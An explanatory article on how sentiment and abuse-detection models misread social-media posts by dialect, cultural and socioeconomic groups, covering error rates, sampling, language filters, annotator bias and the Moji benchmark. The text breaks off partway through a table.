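# Fairness checks for social-media language models across dialect, cultural group and socioeconomic status

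## What does a sentiment model do with tweets, and what happens when it misreads one group?

Sentiment analysis uses software to work out what feeling or opinion a text expresses. The most common systems label each text positive, neutral or negative, while some return a score or name an emotion such as anger or joy. Companies, governments and researchers run these models on social-media posts, especially tweets (posts on Twitter, which became X in 2023), because there are far too many for people to read. A model can be right about most posts but still make unusually many mistakes on posts by one group, such as speakers of a dialect, and fairness checks look for this problem.

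Choosing among the three labels is harder than it looks. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without any openly negative words. Someone who writes that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis may be grieving or only passing on the news, so whoever builds the model has to decide beforehand which label such a post should get.

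People often use a sentiment model to learn about attitudes to one particular target, such as a politician or a vaccine, and the overall tone of a post can then mislead them. Mohammad's example is a tweet from the 2012 US election predicting that Mitt Romney would be a terrible president. Its tone is negative, but its author probably favoured Barack Obama. Researchers therefore also build models of sentiment towards a named target. For *METS-CoV*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) had people with medical training label English tweets about COVID-19 this way. Of 1,612 mentions of vaccines, the annotators judged 157 positive, 186 negative and 1,269 neutral. The researchers hoped that models trained on such data would help health authorities follow attitudes to vaccination and set policy. Because so many mentions were neutral, a model that wrongly marked just one in twenty neutral mentions as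 negative would raise the negative count by about a third.

People who apply sentiment analysis rarely define sentiment. *The Sentiment Problem* (Venkit, Srinath and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 papers on applications of sentiment analysis and found only two that explicitly defined the term.

### Word lists, classifiers and prompted language models

The oldest tools still in wide use are word lists. VADER, a popular one, gives each listed word a positive or negative value, adjusts the values by a few rules for context, and combines them into a score between −1 and +1. The researcher then picks cut-offs. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, a 2026 study of a social network whose users are AI programs, counted scores of 0.05 and above as positive and scores of −0.05 and below as negative. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), which studied online health communities,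 counted scores from −0.1 to 0.1 as neutral. A post that scores 0.07 would be positive in the first study and neutral in the second. Word lists are useful because anyone can look up how much each word contributed, as *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) points out. But they handle context poorly, and a word missing from the list, perhaps because the post's author spelled it another way, contributes nothing.

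Trained classifiers learn from examples. Developers first train a model on a large body of raw text, which gives it a general numerical representation of words and sentences, and then train it further on a smaller set of posts that people have labelled. BERT, an influential model of this type, was first trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. Twitter-RoBERTa is a related model with further training on tweets. Classifiers handle context much better than word lists do, but *When Certainty Is an Artifact* cites earlier work in which their scores also shifted with the length and formality of a text, so writing informally could change the score a post receives.

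Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need only an instruction, not labelled examples. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) prompted GPT models to classify the sentiment of a Reddit post by answering 0 for negative, 1 for neutral or 2 for positive. Researchers still use older methods, often alongside newer ones. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026), for example, compared VADER and Twitter-RoBERTa with several GPT and Claude models on people's reactions to products.

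Switching from one kind of model to another does not necessarily remove a difference between groups. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested word lists, classifiers and language models on posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag each post with their own mood. After filtering, they had 1.7 million posts by people who had stated their gender. All three kinds of model made more errors on the men's posts. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not send the posts to outside services, which limited the language models they could test, so the size of the gap in the biggest commercial models is unknown. The study covers gender rather than dialect or class, but its data are unusually good because the people who wrote the posts supplied both the mood and the gender.

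### Dialect, cultural group and socioeconomic status

A sub-population is a group of authors within the data. The groups of interest here differ by dialect, by culture or by social position.

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. African American English (AAE) is a dialect that many African Americans use, and US studies usually compare it with mainstream American English. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, note that dialects have mostly been spoken rather than written, so developers built their language tools from text in mainstream varieties. With social media, people began to write in dialect much more.

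People in a cultural group share a background, such as a country, religion or tradition, and some expectations that come with it about what is good, rude or funny. Members of different cultural groups may write the same standard English but mean different things by it. Mohammad gives dating and alcohol as examples, since both have much more negative associations in some parts of the world than in others.

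Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position in society, measured by income, education and occupation. It can show in people's spelling, word choice and topics.

These groups overlap. One person may speak AAE at home, belong to a Caribbean church and earn a high salary, and an error in reading that person's posts could come from any of the three or a combination. Dialect, culture and SES are also distinct from race. Blodgett and colleagues stress that some African Americans do not speak AAE and that some AAE speakers are not African American. Black Americans live at every income level, and a recent immigrant from Lagos may report the same race on a census form as a family with two centuries in Georgia but share little of their culture. A study that records only race therefore does not measure dialect, culture or SES, though it may capture some of each.

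### Posts by a group and posts that mention a group

*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of bias in a sentiment model. Bias is implicit when the model misreads posts by members of a group, whatever the posts are about, and explicit when it misreads posts that mention a group, whoever wrote them. The paper illustrates implicit bias with two messages from someone looking forward to visiting a friend's new home. One contains "Yes, I going to be a great guest", and the other "Yup, I goin to be a great guest". The paper's classifier labelled the first positive and the second negative, though neither names any group. The changed words don't indicate the writer's mood, but they may reflect who the writer is.

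Most of the older research concerns text that mentions a group, because testers can write the sentences themselves. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) generated 8,640 sentences from eleven templates, so that pairs differed only in a name or a word like "man" or "woman". They used the sentences to test 219 entries in a research competition. In the anger-intensity task, 34 of 46 entries gave consistently different scores to the male and female versions, with 21 scoring the female versions higher and 13 the male versions. The differences were small, averaging one or two hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1.

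In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took sentences from a community of older bloggers and replaced "old" with "young". Across 15 sentiment tools, the "young" versions were 66% more likely to be rated positive than the originals.

A model could pass every test of this sort and still misread text written in a dialect. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say they did not examine accuracy on text written by different groups. A model can also have both biases. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reviews evidence that detectors of toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language, mistake the mere mention of minorities for abuse and are biased against AAE. Both biases can affect how a detector treats a reclaimed slur that members of a group use among themselves.

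Fairness across dialects, cultures and classes mostly concerns posts *by* a group rather than posts about it. Posts by a group are harder to study because the tester needs real posts and some way of knowing who wrote them, which platforms seldom provide.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model has to pick out negative posts, and people whose judgement everyone accepts have labelled 1,000 posts from each of two groups. In each group, 300 posts are negative and the other 700 are neutral or positive.

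| | Negative posts, found | Negative posts, missed | Other posts, wrongly marked negative | Other posts, correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 240 | 60 | 70 | 630 |
| Group two | 240 | 60 | 175 | 525 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model gets right. For group one that is 240 plus 630 out of 1,000, or 87%.

The false negative rate is the share of posts *with* a given property that the model misses. Here the property is negative sentiment, and the model misses 60 of the 300 negative posts, so the rate is 20%.

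The false positive rate is the share of posts *without* the property to which the model wrongly assigns it. Here that is 70 out of 700, or 10%. "Positive" means that the model assigned the property, not that the post's sentiment is positive, so a false positive here is a harmless post marked as negative.

For group two the false negative rate is again 20%, but the false positive rate is 25% and accuracy drops to 76.5%. If group two writes one post in ten, overall accuracy is still about 86%, almost the same as for group one alone, so a single overall figure can hide the difference between the groups.

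### How two equal groups come to look different

If someone used the model to compare the groups' opinions, it would mark 240 + 70 = 310 of group one's posts as negative and 240 + 175 = 415 of group two's. The published result would be 31% negative posts for group one and 41.5% for group two, although the true rate is 30% for both.

In general, if a share *p* of a group's posts is truly negative, then

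reported share = *p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

If *p* and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, the false gap is (1 − *p*) times the difference in false positive rates, here 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 percentage points. The formula doesn't include sample size, so adding a million posts from the same groups would not reduce the false gap and would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

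The same kind of error can also hide a real difference between groups. If a group had only 11% negative posts but the model misread it at group two's error rates, the model would also label 31% of its posts negative, and an analyst would conclude that it felt the same as group one.

Equal accuracy is not enough either. Suppose a version of the model misses only 10 of group two's 300 negative posts but wrongly marks 120 of the other 700 as negative. It makes 130 errors in 1,000 posts, the same as for group one, so accuracy is 87% for both. Yet it marks 41% of group two's posts as negative, when the true share is 30%. The two error rates need to be reported separately because the result depends on which errors the model makes.

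Smirnov and colleagues estimated how large such illusions could be with real models, counting only missed emotions. If a model misses a share *e* of women's posts that express some emotion and *e* + Δ of men's, women will seem to express it (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − Δ) times as often as men, even if there is no real difference. The false excess was above 10% in 48% of their combinations of model and mood, and reached 50%. In the worked example it is 34%. For scale, they cite a 40% rise in sadness in the US after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.

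When a model misreads one group more often than others, its errors can push a result in any direction. Many researchers believe that errors can only blur a result, so any difference they find must be real, but *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) explains that this holds for little beyond random errors in the simplest kind of statistical model. The team tested Perspective, a toxicity detector from a Google sister company, on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective agreed with human annotators 92% of the time, but it disproportionately mislabeled comments as toxic when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. By Perspective's labels, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, but the human labels showed no detectable relationship between likes and toxicity. The team also reviewed 48 published studies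 that used text classifiers. Although 85% of them reported some measure of the classifier's performance, only one corrected its results for the errors.

### Who bears the cost

Venkit and colleagues found that health is the most common field of application, followed by government and policy. Public health bodies increasingly practise "social listening", the systematic monitoring of public conversation for worries and rumours, according to a 2026 University of Zurich notice about new World Health Organization guidance, which lists bias and equity among the ethical problems. A health department that read 31% and 41.5% as hostility to a vaccine might spend its persuasion budget on people who did not need persuading, and officials might come to regard a whole community as difficult. With a high false negative rate, officials would miss complaints in the data about side effects or a closed clinic.

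People whose posts are misread in opinion research may never find out. Blodgett and colleagues warned in 2016 that sentiment analysis could mischaracterise dialect speakers' opinions or leave them out. Sentiment models can also be biased against words that refer to a group. Díaz and colleagues point out that automated polling could overstate opposition to Medicare and Social Security because posts about these programmes contain words about old age.

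If a platform moderated posts using a detector with the error rates in the table, it would wrongly flag, on average, two of every twenty harmless posts from an author in group one and five of every twenty from an author in group two. A detector that misses more of the abuse written in some dialect leaves the targets of that abuse less protected, and they may well belong to the same community. Money can be at stake too. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in July 2026 that X was using its language model Grok to find accounts that fish for replies and likes, and to remove them from the scheme that pays authors a share of revenue. Grok is not judging sentiment there, but authors could lose income if it misreads how they write.

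## Does drawing tweets at random prevent bias?

METS-CoV is a collection of COVID-19 tweets labelled by people with medical training. In its short ethics statement, Zhou and colleagues write that they retrieved the tweets "in an entirely random manner" and that this should have introduced no new bias, apart from possible problems with unbalanced labels. They also encourage anyone who uses the data to run sanity checks for bias against sub-populations, mentioning socioeconomic status and cultural groups. Those checks would be unnecessary if random retrieval ruled out bias, and the way the team built the dataset supports the advice more than the claim.

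### How METS-CoV chose its tweets

The researchers started from a public list of tweets about COVID-19 posted between February 2020 and September 2021. They removed retweets and non-English tweets, which left 368.8 million. Next they dropped every tweet with a link, because these often repeat someone else's message and don't show what the poster thinks. Finally, they kept only tweets that matched a list of symptom words. That left 2.2 million, about 0.6% of the 368.8 million.

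The team drew 6,000 of these tweets at random, and annotators marked the diseases, drugs, symptoms, vaccines, people, places and organisations in each. The team trained a BERT model on the 6,000, ran it over the remaining tweets and picked 4,000 more in which it had found a higher proportion of drugs and vaccines. People then checked the model's labels.

The random step supplied 6,000 of the 10,000 tweets, from a pool that several rules had already narrowed. "Entirely random" is fair if it means that nobody chose tweets for their author or opinion, but a rule can still favour some authors unintentionally. A symptom list will catch "headache" and might miss "my head killing me". The BERT model could add to the problem, since it learned to recognise drug and vaccine mentions from tweets that had already matched the list. Zhou and colleagues report results by type of mention and tweet length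 but not by author group, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### A random draw copies its sampling frame

A sampling frame is the set of posts left after all the filters have run. A simple random draw gives each post in the frame the same chance of selection and cannot select any other post, so the sample reproduces any imbalance in the frame.

The sampling frame depends first on who uses the platform. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,511 adults between January and June 2026 and found that 18% ever use X. An earlier Pew report, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), found that 10% used it every day.

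| US adults | Ever use X, 2026 (%) | Use X daily, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest income bracket | 14 | 10 |
| Highest income bracket | 24 | 11 |
| High school or less | 14 | 9 |
| College graduate | 22 | 11 |
| White | 16 | 9 |
| Black | 25 | 13 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 12 |

The two surveys used different income brackets (under $30,000 and $100,000 or more in 2026), so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, the income gap is wide in the "ever" figures and almost absent in the "daily" figures. Neither survey measured posting, but daily users presumably write most of the posts, so a researcher who used the "ever" figures to correct for income could easily overcorrect.

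Black adults are more likely than white adults to use X, so a group can make up a larger share of the sampling frame than of the national population. The mix of users can also change quickly. Gottfried and Park report that 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used the platform in 2023, compared with 19% and 24% two years later. A model trained on the METS-CoV tweets from 2020 and 2021 learned from a different mix of users than the platform had in 2025.

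Users also post at very different rates. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) covers practically every public tweet from 24 hours in September 2022: 375 million tweets from 40 million accounts. About 175,000 accounts, or 0.44%, wrote half of them. The least active of those accounts posted 39 times that day, so it was 39 times as likely to turn up in a single random draw as an account that posted once. Some heavy posters are not people, since accounts with over 1,000 posts showed more bot-like behaviour. Among US adults on Twitter, Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter produced 97% of tweets in the summer of 2021.

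Drawing users instead of tweets only helps if researchers then limit how much each user contributes. In *Friends as Sensors*, Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) collected 27 million tweets from about 9,700 random users. The mean was 2,812 tweets per user, but the median was 716. To give users equal weight, a researcher can take the same number of tweets from each, or weight each tweet in inverse proportion to the number its author contributed.

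### Four kinds of "random" sample

Few researchers could sample from all of Twitter. Alizadeh, Zare and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users*, tested four common substitutes over a month in autumn 2022. They collected US tweets from Twitter's free stream of 1% of all posts and from searches by country, by country and language, and by small squares on a map. They dropped bots, organisations, accounts with fewer than 100 tweets and people who did not tweet in English, and kept 10,000 users from each method.

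Users from the 1% stream posted 5.8 tweets a day on average, about twice as many as users from the country and map searches. A model that predicts age and sex from names and profile pictures classified 18% of the stream's users as 19 to 29 years old, compared with about 27% for the other methods. Over 64% of users were male in all four samples. The researchers also estimated the population of each US state from the number of users they found there. Without any correction for age or sex, the stream's estimates were off by 27% on average and the others by 33% to 45%. The stream was the best of the four, but its users were still not representative of the country.

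There is some dispute about whether the stream was random. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014), in *When is it Biased?*, compared four hours of it with a complete feed of tweets containing "syria" and found that its ranking of hashtags looked much like that of a true random sample. Alizadeh and colleagues cite later work showing that Twitter included whatever reached its servers between 657 and 666 milliseconds into each second, so anyone who knew this could time posts to get in. This rule probably doesn't bias the sample by dialect, since a tweet's grammar doesn't affect the millisecond at which it arrives.

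Filtering tweets by location can bias a sample even when the tweets are then drawn at random. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (Pavalanathan and Eisenstein, 2015) compared two ways of finding tweets from the ten largest US metropolitan areas. One used GPS coordinates attached to the tweet, and the other used the city that users had typed into their profiles. Judging by first names, people who posted GPS-tagged tweets were about two years younger on average and slightly more likely to be women. Their tweets also contained more of the non-standard words that mark a particular city, 3.9 per 10,000 words against 2.6. Two researchers could therefore both sample at random and still report different amounts of local dialect in the same place. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built their 2016 collection of AAE tweets from posts with coordinates, most of them sent from phones, so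 it may overrepresent younger users.

There is less direct evidence on keyword filters like the METS-CoV symptom list. Alizadeh and colleagues say that most researchers pick keywords in an ad hoc way and usually end up with biased ones. *Easy-access online social media metrics are associated with misinformation sharing activity* (2024) adds, without testing it, that collecting by keyword tends to over-represent very active or partisan users.

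### When the language filter throws out a dialect

The clearest case of a filter working against a dialect is the filter meant to remove foreign languages, because software does not always recognise AAE as English. In 2017, Blodgett and O’Connor’s *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* reported that langid.py, a popular free tool, classified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. ("Den" is "then", and "finna" marks something about to happen.)

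The pair then tested four tools on 20,000 tweets. Half used wording typical of Black neighbourhoods and half used wording typical of white neighbourhoods, according to a statistical model that links tweets to census data. Nearly all the tweets were in English, so labelling one as another language was almost always a mistake. Short tweets are harder to classify, and tweet length differed between the two groups, so the researchers compared only tweets of similar length. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each tool recognised as English.

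| | Up to 5 words, Black-aligned | Up to 5 words, white-aligned | Over 15 words, Black-aligned | Over 15 words, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter's own tag | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

In long tweets the gap is small, and for Twitter's tag it reverses. But 41.7% of the Black-aligned messages in the collection had five words or fewer. Blodgett and O'Connor calculate that an analyst who relied on Twitter's tag would undercount African American speakers' opinions in short messages by 27% relative to white speakers' opinions (1 − 54.0/73.7). By missing short messages, the tag would exclude about 19% of all Black-aligned tweets, compared with 11% of white-aligned tweets with the same mix of lengths.

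This may not have affected METS-CoV badly, because its tweets are mostly long, commonly around 50 words. The loss could be serious for a project that collects short reactions to a product or a speech.

These tools are old and may have improved since. More recently, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters of the kind developers use to clean web text before training a language model. Thirteen, including language filters, were more likely to remove text in AAE than text in white mainstream English. The result can't be applied directly to tweets, and there is some doubt about how much of the text was really AAE. The team identified it with a classifier built on tweets. When three AAE speakers read texts that the classifier had selected from another web collection, they saw features of AAE in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those the classifier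 had rated most likely to be AAE.

A tweet that the filter discards reaches neither the sentiment model nor the test set. A team could therefore find equal error rates on the remaining tweets even if the filter had removed a fifth of what one group wrote.

### Small groups stay small

Suppose the frame is perfect, and one group writes 5% of the tweets in it. About 5% of a random sample will then come from that group, whether the sample has a thousand tweets or a million. Now suppose a model is right about 60% of the group's tweets and 80% of all tweets. If *a* is its accuracy for everyone else, then

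0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × *a* = 80%,

which makes *a* about 81%. The headline figure describes the majority almost perfectly and is 20 points too high for the group. If the developers fixed the problem completely and brought the group up to 81%, the headline would rise by one point. For comparison, the accuracy of the best sentiment model on METS-CoV varied by about 0.8 of a point merely from one training run to another. Someone watching only the average could mistake the repair for noise.

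METS-CoV also contains a real case of an average hiding a failure, although it involves rare labels, not rare authors. IAN, one of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, labelled 77.2% of vaccine mentions correctly. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored the same, because 183 of the 237 vaccine mentions in the test set were neutral. The best model scored only 79.2%, but it was far better at recognising praise and criticism. Its F1, a measure that falls when a model does poorly on the rarer labels, was 62 out of 100, compared with 31 for IAN.

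Reporting results by group would expose this sort of gap, but a random sample may contain too few of the group's tweets to report on. Only 34 of those 237 vaccine mentions were negative. If a group wrote 5% of the tweets and talked about vaccines as everyone else did, it would account for about 12 mentions, one or two of them negative, which is too few to estimate a false negative rate. Alizadeh and colleagues ran into the same shortage even with 10,000 users per sample. Between seven and eleven states lacked at least one combination of age and sex, such as women aged 30 to 39.

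### Why training favours the majority's usage

Developers usually train a classifier to minimize its average error, with each example counting equally. When groups use a phrase differently, the classifier therefore learns the larger group's usage.

Take a phrase that one group mostly uses as praise and everyone else mostly uses as a complaint. The group writes 5% of the tweets that contain it. The phrase is positive in 80% of the group's uses and in 10% of everyone else's, and negative in the rest. Over all tweets it is positive in

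0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%

of cases. A model that cannot see the author, and has nothing else to go on, does best by calling the phrase negative every time. It is then right in 86.5% of cases, which looks respectable. It is wrong about 10% of the majority's uses and 80% of the group's.

More random data would only make the 13.5% estimate more precise. Having the model report a probability instead of a label would not help much either, because "13.5% likely to be positive" is correct on average but a little too high for the majority and far too low for the group.

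For "positive" to become the better guess, the group would have to write more than 57% of the tweets that contain the phrase. A group that writes 5% of all tweets would reach 57% if it used the phrase about 25 times as often as other people. That is plausible for a dialect word like "finna", but not for an ordinary word that everybody uses. Training data may contain few examples of a distinctive dialect word, but most of them come from people who mean the same thing by it. Common words that carry a different feeling in one group are therefore more dangerous, and they are also harder for an outsider to spot.

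Real tweets offer other clues. A modern model reads all the words together, so it might learn that the phrase is praise when "finna" appears beside it. But it has to learn this from the group's 5% of examples. Even if it read all the group's uses correctly, its measured accuracy would rise by only four points on tweets with that phrase, and by next to nothing over the whole collection. If annotators misread the group's praise as complaint, even that small gain would disappear.

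One way to reduce this bias is to give the model information about the author. Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Sociolinguistics*, a survey of research on language and society, cite studies in which sentiment tools improved when researchers accounted for how usage varies between social groups. They also point out that an author's age or gender is usually hardest to predict with software from the texts where knowing it would help most.

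### What random sampling is good for

None of this justifies picking tweets by hand, because a random draw stops researchers from choosing, knowingly or not, the tweets that suit their model or theory. It also turns up cases nobody would have thought to look for.

Random sampling also tests a model under realistic conditions. Zhou and colleagues left the surplus of neutral mentions in their data to show the actual distribution of sentiment. Suppose a model finds 80% of negative mentions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On the 237 vaccine mentions, it would flag about 27 correctly and 20 wrongly, so 57% of its flags would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral mentions, 80% of its flags would be right, and a health department that relied on that figure would overestimate the model's accuracy in flagging real tweets. NaijaHate and HateDay, two datasets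 for testing hate-speech detectors, also include random samples of tweets to make the tests realistic.

Stratified sampling keeps most of these benefits while including enough people from small groups. The researcher divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each one, taking extra from the small groups. Each case from an oversampled group then gets less weight, so that the overall figures match the population. For example, one of the two surveys that Gottfried and Park used sorted US addresses into ten strata by the race, ethnicity and education of the neighbourhood. Areas that were at least three-quarters Hispanic, and where at least 65% of people had no education beyond high school, held 1.4% of addresses but received 9.4% of the invitations. The survey invited nearly 1,800 households in these areas, compared with about 260 under a simple random draw.

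A simple random sample of 1,500 test tweets would include about 75 from a group that writes 5% of all tweets. A stratified sample could instead take 750 from the group and 750 from everyone else, then weight the two accuracies by 0.05 and 0.95 to estimate overall accuracy. The uncertainty about the group's accuracy would shrink by about two thirds, while the uncertainty about overall accuracy would grow by about a third. That seems a good trade for anyone who cares about the group.

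Sampling by group is difficult because the researcher has to know which group each author belongs to before drawing the sample. The pollsters started from addresses, so they could look up the make-up of a neighbourhood in census figures, but only 0.5% of the tweets in Pfeffer and colleagues' complete day carried a location. The METS-CoV team could enrich its sample with 4,000 extra tweets about drugs and vaccines because a tweet's words show its topic, but authors rarely state their income or upbringing in a tweet.

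Stratified sampling also cannot recover tweets that a language filter has already removed, and it does not fix the bias that comes from training to minimize average error. Even if the group wrote half of the training tweets that contain the disputed phrase, the phrase would be positive in only 45% of them, so the model's best single guess would still be "negative".

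## How do labels and training teach a model to misread a dialect?

A model trained on plenty of AAE tweets can still misread them, because it learns to repeat the annotators' labels, including their mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from abuse detection, where annotators judge whether a post is offensive or hateful. This evidence is also relevant to sentiment analysis, because an annotator who mistakes a friendly greeting for an insult will probably also label it as negative.

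### When annotators don't know the dialect

In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the toxicity detector Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. Perspective was trained on labels from crowdworkers who knew nothing about the author of the text they were labelling.

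The team tested whether more context would change such labels by showing 1,351 tweets to paid online workers, five for each tweet. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, which software estimated from the wording, and a third group was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows their answers for the AAE tweets, in percent.

| | Could offend anyone: yes | Could offend anyone: maybe | Offends me: yes |
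|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1 | 22.7 | 23.2 |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1 | 28.4 | 18.0 |

The extra information cut the share of tweets that workers thought could offend anyone by between a fifth and a third. Only the instruction about race made a statistically significant difference to whether the tweets offended the workers themselves. Since the tweets were the same, the higher figure partly reflects what the first set of workers didn't know. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, because three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back from calling tweets offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced.

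Hiring more Black annotators may not change how AAE posts are labelled, because annotators' race had no detectable effect on their ratings of AAE posts in either of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In the first, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators. Conservatives and people with more traditional values found AAE somewhat more offensive in the second study, though the associations were weak. Both studies compared annotators by race, not by whether they spoke AAE. In-group annotators, who label posts in their own dialect, might have answered differently. A later study of emotion detection, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), used such annotators.

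### How a majority vote removes a minority reading

Most datasets keep only the label that most annotators chose. Suppose one annotator in five can tell that a certain kind of tweet is harmless banter, and the other four take it for abuse. If a project assigns five random annotators to each tweet, a tweet of this kind is labeled harmless only when at least three of them recognize the banter, which happens about 6% of the time. With eleven annotators per tweet, it is labeled harmless about 1% of the time. Adding annotators from the same pool helps cancel out careless mistakes, but it also makes a misreading shared by most of the pool more likely to become the label.

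The finished dataset then doesn't record the disagreement. The test labels usually come from the same kind of vote, so a model that read the tweet as AAE speakers do would score lower for it.

Sap and colleagues consider majority labels inadequate for judging toxicity. They suggest that models instead learn the spread of annotators' answers or predict how particular annotators would respond. This would preserve a minority reading as long as at least one annotator holds it. Whoever uses the model would still have to decide whose reading counts. For example, a platform that removes posts must either remove a post or leave it up, even when annotators disagree.

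### Classifiers inherit the labels

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether a classifier trained on many thousands of tweets would average out such mistakes. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, published by Waseem and Hovy (2016), Waseem (2016), Davidson and others (2017), Golbeck and others (2017) and Founta and others (2018). They then ran each classifier on tweets that were in none of the collections, from users whose wording was mostly typical of either Black or white neighbourhoods, according to the model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets and census data. For each group they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets and averaged the results.

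| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged (%) | White-aligned tweets flagged (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| | Racism and sexism | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
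| Founta | Hate | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| | Spam | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Nine of the eleven ratios are clearly above 1. The annotators' expertise did not obviously help. Waseem's annotators were feminist and anti-racism activists, but the classifier trained on their labels still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often.

These ratios compare how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly, because nobody had checked which of the new tweets were abusive. Some of the gap could come from words that one group uses more. A spelling of the n-word ending in -a, which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only tweets that contained this word. The classifier trained on the Davidson data flagged practically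 all of them in both groups. It classified 58% of the Black-aligned tweets as hateful and 42% as offensive, compared with 65% and 35% of the white-aligned tweets. Much of the original gap may therefore come from a few words that the classifier flags no matter who uses them, which is still a serious problem for people who use them as a friendly form of address.

*Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found a similar pattern in the Founta labels themselves. The study used software to sort about 75,000 tweets into 30 topics by their vocabulary. Two topics, both full of swearing, were much more common in tweets labelled abusive, and one of them was also strongly associated with AAE. In a typical tweet from that topic, somebody swore about Mississippi but felt they had to be there for moments like these, which does not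 seem abusive. The association may look stronger than it is, because the software that estimates dialect could be relying on the same swear words as the annotators.

The way researchers collect abusive tweets makes the problem worse. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that at most about 3% of tweets are harmful, so a random sample would waste most of the annotators' time. Researchers instead search for offensive keywords, some of which are everyday words in AAE. In the Davidson data, annotators labelled 98% of the AAE tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 80% of the mainstream tweets. In the Founta data, the figures were 84% and 26%. Even if every label were correct, AAE would help predict the "abusive" label in such data.

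Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Davidson data. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned tweets. Its accuracy was still higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), because almost all the AAE tweets were labelled abusive and a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would match most of the labels.

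### Moji: a shortcut built on purpose

The Moji benchmark shows the effect of skewed data on sentiment models without using labels from annotators. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, started from the tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had collected and kept those whose estimated dialect was at least 80% certain. They labelled tweets happy or sad by checking for emojis from a happy list and a sad list, and threw out tweets with both kinds. They then deleted the emojis so that a model would have to work out the mood from the words.

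*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 100,000 training tweets. Half of these are happy and half are in AAE, but the combinations of sentiment and dialect are deliberately uneven in size. The 8,000 test tweets are split evenly across those combinations.

| | Training tweets | Test tweets | The rule "AAE means happy, mainstream means sad" |
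|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 40% | 25% | Right |
| Happy, mainstream | 10% | 25% | Wrong |
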